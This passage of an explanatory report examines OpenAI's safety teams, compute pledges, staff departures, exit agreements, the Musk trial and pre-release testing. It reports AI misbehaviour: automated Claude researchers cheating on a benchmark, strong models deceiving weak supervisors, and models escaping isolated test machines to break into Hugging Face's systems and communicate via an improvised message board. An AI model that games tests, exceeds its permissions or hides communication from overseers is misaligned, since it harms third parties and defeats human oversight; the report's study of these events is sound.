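Ten million dollars in grants was a lot for a young field, and OpenAI invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply. But the pledged compute alone would have been worth about eleven times as much in 2024, on the narrowest estimate above.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Other researchers have tried to improve the method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists attempts to combine several weak supervisors, to have models debate each other, and to adjust the confidence term during training. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model judges whether it needs the weak model's labels. The paper also acknowledges two remaining problems. Its strong and weak models differed only in size, while future models may also reason and plan differently from their supervisors, and other researchers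 have observed strong models deceiving weak ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic, where Leike now works on the same problem, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a preference task similar to the one OpenAI's team had failed to solve. Their best attempt recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. After five days they had recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000 in compute and model use.

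The 97 percent overstates how far the problem is solved. Both the supervisor and the student were small, freely available models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics but only 47 percent on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, it made no measurable difference. The AI researchers also cheated. On mathematics problems, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. People caught this and disqualified the result.

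Anthropic has since applied the same approach to other alignment problems. In August 2026 it described an experiment in which Claude trained models by itself to do better on public tests for failures such as deception. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in its production systems. These protocols are the wider family of methods for supervising models that may outperform people.

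### What more compute would have bought

In 2023 and 2024, more chips would mainly have let the team run more and larger experiments. Burns and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open questions, several of which required a lot of computing. One was whether a preference model trained by a weak supervisor would still work once a chatbot had been trained to score highly on it, or whether the chatbot would learn to exploit its errors. Another was whether the results would hold for long, complicated answers as well as yes-or-no questions. The team's planned tests on deliberately misaligned models would also have needed chips. Experiments on small models can give misleading answers to questions like these, and large models are expensive to train repeatedly.

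A relatively modest amount of compute might have supported a lot of the team's research. The team had about 25 people when it closed, and one percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 would have been worth about $50 million, or $2 million per person.

Before Leike's automated researcher existed, so few people would have found it hard to make good use of much more compute. The study by Wen and colleagues supports his idea that compute can be turned into alignment research, at least on a problem with a clear score. But it relied on a model from 2026, and with that model, $18,000 was enough. The authors, who include Leike, say the number of human researchers is what now limits alignment research. They expect the hard part to become designing tests that automated researchers can't cheat. Extra chips in 2023 wouldn't have solved that problem. Nor would they have removed the differences between GPT-4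 and a superhuman model, which made the first paper's results uncertain.

The full 20 percent would therefore have been unlikely to produce a way to align superintelligence by May 2024. A few percent, delivered reliably, would plausibly have let the team learn sooner whether its methods worked on large models. Even negative results would have been useful, because OpenAI was still relying on human feedback to align each new model.

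## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Over the next two years OpenAI closed two other teams concerned with AGI and repeatedly changed the leadership of the safety teams it kept. By late 2026 nobody who had led a safety team in 2023 still led one.

### The teams and their jobs

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, the same month the company announced Superalignment. OpenAI eventually stopped looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to Techyes' *Openai split its trust and safety team* (2023), a repost of a news item from that December. The company later also had two smaller teams that worked on its readiness for AGI and on its mission.

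| Team | Its job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Safety Systems | Making models safe to deploy | It continued, under research managers by 2026 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for severe risks | OpenAI divided its work by subject in 2026 but denies disbanding it |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
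| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |

OpenAI set up the first three teams while it had both a market lead and a capability lead, as one would expect of a leader with room to be cautious. But creating a team takes fewer resources than supplying it, as OpenAI showed when it refused requests from Superalignment for compute.

### The end of Superalignment

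Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a couple of days later (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). On 17 May OpenAI confirmed that Superalignment would no longer be a separate team. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024).

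It isn't clear whether the team broke up because its leaders left. Bloomberg presented the dissolution as following their departure, but OpenAI said the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that's right, OpenAI was already breaking up the team before Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving, and the reorganisation may have helped drive them out. The company may also have wanted to present the change as planned rather than as a reaction to two embarrassing resignations.

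OpenAI dissolved the team eleven weeks after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, so the dissolution is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated safety while it still led in capabilities. The team's compute shortage is better evidence because it began earlier.

### Who left and who stayed

The best public count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. He was counting people who worked on keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. He said the others had decided individually to leave over several months.

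Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on what former colleagues told him. But much of the loss can be checked, because Goldman names eight people who had left in addition to Sutskever and Leike. They include Collin Burns, the first author of the team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work and went to Anthropic in August.

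The figure of 16 is the number of people from the original group who stayed. It doesn't appear to include anyone OpenAI hired during those months, so the number of people working on AGI safety may have fallen by less than half. It also leaves out employees who worked on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The departures alone don't show that OpenAI abandoned the subject, though replacing experienced researchers like Burns and Leike would have taken time.

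OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own count of safety staff, in 2024 or since, or to have said what share of its employees work on safety. Any such figure would depend heavily on how safety work is defined. A researcher who trains models to refuse requests for malware might count as safety staff, product staff or both, especially after OpenAI placed safety researchers in other groups.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

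OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years at the company. Other departments absorbed his team, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. When he left, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI lost a source of internal advice when it closed the team, and that loss is harder to measure than lost research.

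A month earlier, Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had recently closed the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had made the reassignments (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

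The team's name has caused some confusion. Gizmodo suggested it was the successor to Superalignment, and Ropek's TechCrunch article described its purpose as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values. But another version of that article, which Ftrain quotes, says the team's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer also describes its job as promoting the mission. Seven people with that job did not replace 25 alignment researchers, and closing their team probably had little effect on technical research.

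### Preparedness and Safety Systems

The Preparedness team tests OpenAI's models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. It works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for this testing and for deciding whether to release a model. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all".

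Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the preparedness work, with Tejal Patwardhan managing it day to day. By April 2025 he had left the post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. It had also put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, oversaw decisions about which safeguards a model needed. The committee's leadership would rotate every year, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh perspectives.

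OpenAI doesn't appear to have named another head of Preparedness until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

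Constantin points out that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams responsible for different risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two accounts differ mainly on whether people studying separate risks under one manager still form a team. The practical question is whether anyone below Jain assesses all of a model's risks together, and OpenAI's statement mentioned no such person.

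Safety Systems kept its name longer, but it also lost its leaders. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke ran the team for two years and left in the summer of 2026, after a reorganisation that merged safety with research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Jain would work under her, at first as interim head of safety systems.

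Agarwal, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer. Sales and operations executives left within the same few weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But frequent changes of leadership may do more harm in safety work, because a new head has to learn what earlier tests found and what the company promised to do about it. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it had been hard to find out what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

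### The case for merging safety with research

OpenAI has described merging its teams as a way to make safety work more useful. In 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, according to WIRED. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

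There is a good practical argument for putting safety researchers in the group that trains the model. They can change the data and the rewards while the model is still learning, and they find out sooner what the company plans to build next. A separate team that receives a nearly finished model can test it and recommend extra safeguards, but it often has little time to change how the model behaves.

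Separating a safety team can also damage its working relationships. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders quit, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create conflict between the two groups. The disputes over compute make this plausible, because Superalignment had to ask research managers for chips that they also wanted for other projects, and they may have seen its requests as competition.

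Another defence of the 2024 decision is that long-term safety research deserved less attention. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought fears that AI threatens humanity were overblown. On their view, OpenAI would lose little by moving people to more immediate problems. But OpenAI could hardly make this argument itself, because it had said in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it.

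### The case for a separate team

Research on systems that don't yet exist rarely helps with the next release. When a researcher's manager has a deadline for a model, urgent tasks tend to displace long-term research, even if nobody decides to stop it. A separate team protects that research by having some people work only on it. The research can eventually benefit products too. Goldman credits AGI safety researchers with some of the most effective ways of controlling current models.

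A separate team can also have its own budget and a leader who argues for it. Outsiders can ask what the team received and what it produced. After OpenAI spread the Superalignment researchers across the company, outsiders had a much harder time checking whether the pledged compute was going to the work it was meant for.

A safety team's independence matters most when safety and speed conflict. Someone whose manager is responsible for a launch may hesitate to argue for delaying it. The head of a separate team can take an objection to the chief executive or the board without going through the people whose work it would slow down. The Information reported the case for the merger but thought critics had good reason for doubt, because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

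Superalignment had its own name and leaders but no compute of its own, so its troubles are weak evidence against having separate safety teams.

### Authority after the mergers

In July 2023 one of Superalignment's two leaders was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. By 2026 the head of safety reported to a vice president who was also responsible for research. The Information had reported that spring that safety now came under Chen, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a blog post and so a weaker source than the original report. Sharing a manager with research may help safety researchers get access to models and chips quickly. But if their tests suggest delaying a model, that manager has to weigh the delay against her responsibility for research.

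Reporting lines don't determine who can stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews models regardless of which teams its members belong to, and a board committee oversees safety decisions. Leading a separate team also doesn't guarantee much security in the role, since OpenAI moved Mądry to other work without a public explanation.

An incident in the summer of 2026 is better evidence of how the organisation worked in practice. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and a model using an improvised message board in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in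 early July didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the models' communication.

OpenAI has since promised to clarify when staff should escalate a concern, who must act on it, and who may halt or restart a run. This suggests that staff didn't know, or didn't agree on, who had that authority. OpenAI had both a head of Preparedness and a separate safety systems team in February, and by the spring safety reportedly came under research. The failure therefore doesn't clearly count against either arrangement, since neither helps if a warning never reaches someone with the power to act on it.

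The same incident partly supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Measures developed for products can evidently change a model's behavior a great deal. But OpenAI hadn't applied them to this internal test. It also hadn't used its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Researchers focused on products could easily miss a gap like this, while a team responsible for safety across the whole company would naturally look for it.

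Safety staff also need to be able to disagree without losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. If Korbak is right, safety staff had little protection when they objected.

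### Whether long-term work continued

Alignment research continued after Superalignment closed. OpenAI still had a head of alignment in 2026, and in its August account it described training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. OpenAI was responding to failures in models it had already built. This work overlaps with the long-term research Leike had planned, because by then models could deceive, cooperate and get around controls in ways that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023.

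OpenAI hasn't published how much staff or compute it gives to alignment, so outsiders can't tell how many people continued work on Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher after the team closed. Many of the people with the most experience of that work, including Leike, had left. Axios cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through another messy reorganisation in August 2026, so even researchers who stayed may have had trouble keeping long projects going.

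In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their staff don't depend on OpenAI's research managers for promotion, so they can examine the company's alignment work more freely than its own employees can. But they can't replace a long-term research team.

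## What did departing staff say, and how reliable is their testimony?

Many of the safety researchers who left OpenAI gave no public reason. Those who did had various complaints, only some of them about safety resources. Leike wrote that his team lacked compute. Others objected to OpenAI's speed, distrusted its leaders, or thought no company was ready for AGI. A former employee could be right that OpenAI was racing recklessly and still not know how much compute its safety researchers had.

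### Leike's posts and OpenAI's reply

Leike's last day at OpenAI was Thursday 16 May 2024. The next day, he wrote in a thread on X that he disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point, according to CNN (2024).

Leike's most specific claim was that, over the previous few months, his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and its research had become harder and harder to do. He co-led the team, so he knew this firsthand. The timing also fits the account of Fortune's (2024) sources, who said the shortage got worse after November 2023. But Leike gave no figures, and he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent pledge.

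Leike also claimed more broadly that over the past years OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is a judgement about priorities, which outsiders can't check as easily as a budget. He had joined OpenAI in 2021, so "the past years" included the whole period in which no rival matched GPT-4. By his account, then, the company was already neglecting safety before competitors caught up.

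Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its "bandwidth" preparing for future models. Besides alignment, he listed security, monitoring, resistance to attacks, confidentiality and effects on society. His complaint therefore covered staff time and managers' attention as well as chips, and it concerned work well beyond his own team's.

Altman replied the same day, saying Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. On Saturday Brockman published a longer reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, which he and Altman had both signed. They wrote that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help show the way. They said OpenAI needed a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, and harmony between safety and capabilities work. For example, they wrote that OpenAI had kept improving GPT-4's behaviour and abuse monitoring after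 seeing how people used the model.

On this view, money and staff devoted to products also contribute to safety research, because a company learns what goes wrong by releasing real models and then fixes it, rather than trying to solve the problem in theory beforehand. The two men added that they didn't yet know when future systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that it was fine to delay launches to meet it.

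Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Leike's complaint about compute. The experiments his team planned on large models were also empirical, and the dispute was over the chips to run them. Altman and Brockman named scalable oversight, one of the team's main subjects, as a hard problem OpenAI still had to solve. They didn't mention compute or the 20 percent pledge, and they didn't deny that the team had been short of chips.

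Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) suggested that the resignations could reveal a larger divide within the company, but were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent over its strategy of speed. But staff kept resigning and criticising that strategy for more than two years.

### Complaints about speed, secrecy and readiness

Kokotajlo had resigned after gradually losing trust in OpenAI's leaders. In June 2024 he said publicly that they were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI, which is a complaint about strategy. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few specifics he and his fellow critics had given. His one concrete example was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The estimate he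 gave in August of how many safety researchers had left is much more useful evidence about resources.

Confidentiality may explain some of this vagueness. Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter on the subject, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, and TIME counted eleven from OpenAI. Six of those eleven signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

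The signatories made no specific allegation against OpenAI. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they don't have to share. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling the public, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, which many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not.

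The letter asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to let staff speak publicly if they protected trade secrets, and not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks when there was no adequate anonymous process. The letter contains nothing about compute, staff numbers or testing time, but it helps explain why outsiders had so little information about them.

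William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team who also signed the letter, was more specific when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that, for long periods, weaknesses in its internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Leike had also said OpenAI needed to do more on security.

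Two other well-known departures provide less evidence about OpenAI in particular. Brundage's warning about readiness for AGI covered every leading developer, and he also said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI and left late in 2024, wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. He argued that no developer had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. His argument supports the view that competition harms safety, but he didn't describe the resources OpenAI's safety teams received.

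David Robinson, who resigned in October 2026, was unusually well placed to judge how OpenAI prepared its launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. He must have joined around spring 2023, so he was there during OpenAI's long lead and when it ended.

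In an essay for the Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thought necessary. He mostly blamed its culture. He argued that very confident people begin by assuming they can solve problems as they arise. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Altman and Brockman had defended much the same approach in their reply to Leike. Robinson thought AI had become too powerful for trial and error and needed safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

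Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also proposed that, before building significantly more capable systems, they develop the science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

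Robinson's criticism is mainly about time and care rather than compute. He wrote it after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. That incident and others like it support his case about 2026, but they are weaker evidence about how OpenAI behaved in 2023, when it was far ahead.

### The exit agreements

Testimony was scarce before May 2024 partly because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed its terms in an article that Willison quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

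She later obtained company documents. According to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI gave former employees seven days to sign in two cases that Vox reviewed, which left them little time to find a lawyer. Most former employees gave in. When one man refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him it could prevent him from selling it.

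Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a clause on cancelling it, but said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Gizmodo reported that his signature and Jason Kwon's appear on some of the documents that gave OpenAI this power. Two months later, Kwon assured senators that OpenAI was keeping its compute pledge. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman lied. Whether or not he knew, the episode is a good reason to check executives' assurances against company records.

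OpenAI changed its documents and released most former employees from the ban on criticism, but few of them had publicly confirmed their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, to act against agreements that discourage staff from raising concerns with regulators (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). US Senator Grassley then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

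Before May 2024, a former employee who said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet under these terms to protect equity that could be worth a million dollars. Those who spoke took a real risk, because on the terms that Piper described, critics stood to lose their equity whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Leike posted his criticism before OpenAI had released anyone from the terms.

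People rarely risk that much money for a complaint they don't believe, so the agreements make it more likely that these early critics were sincere. They could still have been wrong about parts of the company they didn't see. The argument is weaker for critics who spoke out after OpenAI changed its terms, because they risked much less money.

### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit gave some of these people a chance to testify under oath and face cross-examination in the spring of 2026. But the trial was a poor way to find out what resources OpenAI had given to safety, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited discussion of AI's dangers. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

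Witnesses still described OpenAI's safety work, because Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its mission to make money. Musk added little. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk what he knew about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk asked why it would be a card.

The most relevant witness on his side was Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. She testified on 7 May that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When OpenAI closed her team in 2024, it offered members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that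 work. About half the team left rather than move to other jobs, according to a press report reposted by SarkariForms.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that AI needs huge amounts of compute, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's lawyer had a point, because Leike's plan for an automated researcher would have taken more chips than a small nonprofit could buy. Product revenue could therefore have paid for large-scale safety research. It doesn't follow that OpenAI used the money that way, and Leike complained that his team didn't get enough of the compute.

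Campbell made two other statements that helped the defence. She said she had signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return, though she explained that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She also said that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Neither statement contradicts her account of how OpenAI changed, and her willingness to concede points against the side that called her makes the rest of her testimony more believable.

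Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until November 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the board was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight and about lies, and had heard worries from other senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Altman testified that he hadn't tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

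McCauley testified about the board's authority and didn't claim that OpenAI gave safety too little money or staff. A board can delay a dangerous release only if it knows about the release and what the tests found, and OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive for much of that information. McCauley was a director who lost confidence in Altman and resigned when he returned, so she had a reason to defend the decision to fire him. But Musk's lawyers cited similar criticism from former director Helen Toner, former technology chief Mira Murati, and Sutskever.

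Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer told the jury that no board should tolerate such conduct. The lawyer still had to prove those assumptions, so Schizer's opinion doesn't help establish whether OpenAI skipped the review.

The defence called witnesses who disputed that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety. Altman argued that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios. Jeremy Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and an OpenAI director, said that in his experience the company had not prioritised profit over safety. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams that included safety systems, preparedness,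 model policy and investigations.

Kolter gave the closest thing to an official count of safety staff. His count doesn't conflict with Kokotajlo's much smaller one, because Kolter included people who build safeguards for current products. OpenAI clearly had a substantial safety staff by 2026. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after the Superalignment team closed, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the team's struggle to get compute.

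Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments, according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026). His best-known testimony concerned a staff meeting in February 2018, when Musk was leaving to develop AGI elsewhere. Achiam objected that racing towards AGI would be unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy.

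This story damages Musk's image as a defender of safety, but it is irrelevant to what OpenAI did after ChatGPT. Achiam also said under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, which gave him a strong interest in the company's success.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about and supported its plans for a for-profit subsidiary long before he sued in 2024. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

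The verdict decided only the question of when Musk should have sued. It didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him or neglected safety, or which witnesses were telling the truth about either, so it doesn't vindicate OpenAI's safety record or discredit Campbell or McCauley.

Even if Musk had sued in time, the case probably wouldn't have settled the question of resources either. He claimed that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders breached it when they turned to profit. His lawyer also argued that they had failed to prioritise safety as the company's founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). But safety was only one part of a case about who was entitled to the money, and the court could have decided the case without knowing how many chips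 any safety team received.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The critics differ widely in what they could see for themselves.

| Person | Date | Main complaint | Direct knowledge | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Too little compute; products before safety | Co-led Superalignment | Had lost arguments over resources |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | Reckless race to AGI | Worked on governance | Gave few specifics |
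| Saunders | September 2024 | Speed before rigour; weak security | Worked on Superalignment | Had joined a public campaign |
| Brundage | October 2024 | No developer ready for AGI | Advised on AGI readiness | Judged the whole field |
| Adler | January 2025 | Dangerous pace of development | Led safety research | Judged the whole field |
| Campbell | May 2026 | Shift from research to products | Worked on AGI readiness | Testified for a rival's owner |
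| McCauley | May 2026 | Dishonesty towards the board | Was a director until 2023 | Was on the losing side of the board dispute |
| Robinson | October 2026 | Too little care before launches | Oversaw safety reports | Wrote mainly about recent failures |

Only Leike complained specifically about compute. The anonymous sources in Fortune support him, but their account isn't fully independent of his, because it appeared four days after his posts and some of the sources had presumably worked for him.

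The claim that products came before safety has broader support. Leike, Campbell and Robinson worked in different teams, and Robinson was describing the company more than two years after Leike left. They could have influenced one another, but the complaint recurred under several safety leaders and through two years of reorganisations, so it is hard to dismiss as one team's grievance.

Leike may be biased because he joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his posts, and Anthropic benefits if people think OpenAI is careless. But the chip shortage he complained about may also have led him to look for an employer who would provide more. In any case, OpenAI could have denied the shortage and didn't. Kokotajlo went on to run a nonprofit research group, so the objection about Leike's new employer doesn't apply to him.

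Anonymous testimony is harder to assess because readers can't judge the speaker's motives or knowledge. But documents backed up what former employees had told Piper about the exit agreements, and Altman admitted that the equity clause existed, so the complaint about the agreements is the best supported. No comparable document has emerged about compute.

Public critics are also a small and unrepresentative group. People who leave a company over a disagreement are more likely to speak about it than people who leave for a better salary, and Kolter's 200 safety staff far outnumber the critics who have spoken by name. In September 2026, Brockman told CNBC that OpenAI's executive departures were not unusual, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Ordinary turnover can't explain the reasons Leike and Robinson gave.

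Employees who stayed and didn't speak out may have been satisfied with the resources they got, but they also had salaries, shares and careers to protect, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Four serving employees signed the June 2024 letter anonymously, and some of the signatories wrote that they feared retaliation.

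## How long were OpenAI's models tested before release?

Outside experts tested GPT-4 for about six months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had only days with o3, a more capable model. These periods cover different kinds of testing, although press reports often compare them. GPT-4's six months also began before ChatGPT existed.

### What testers look for

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post about an update that went wrong, describes the company's usual checks. Automated tests score a new model on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and on how well it holds a conversation. Staff who know how OpenAI wants its models to behave also do a "vibe check", spending a lot of time talking to the model to look for faults that the scores miss. Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly measure how much the model would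 help someone who wanted to do harm. Once a model has passed, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users to see whether they prefer it to the old one.

For its most capable models, OpenAI adds the Preparedness team's tests for severe risks. It also organises red teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to make the model misbehave. Most reports of shortened testing concern this extra work, which can require specialists and laboratory studies.

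### GPT-4's six months

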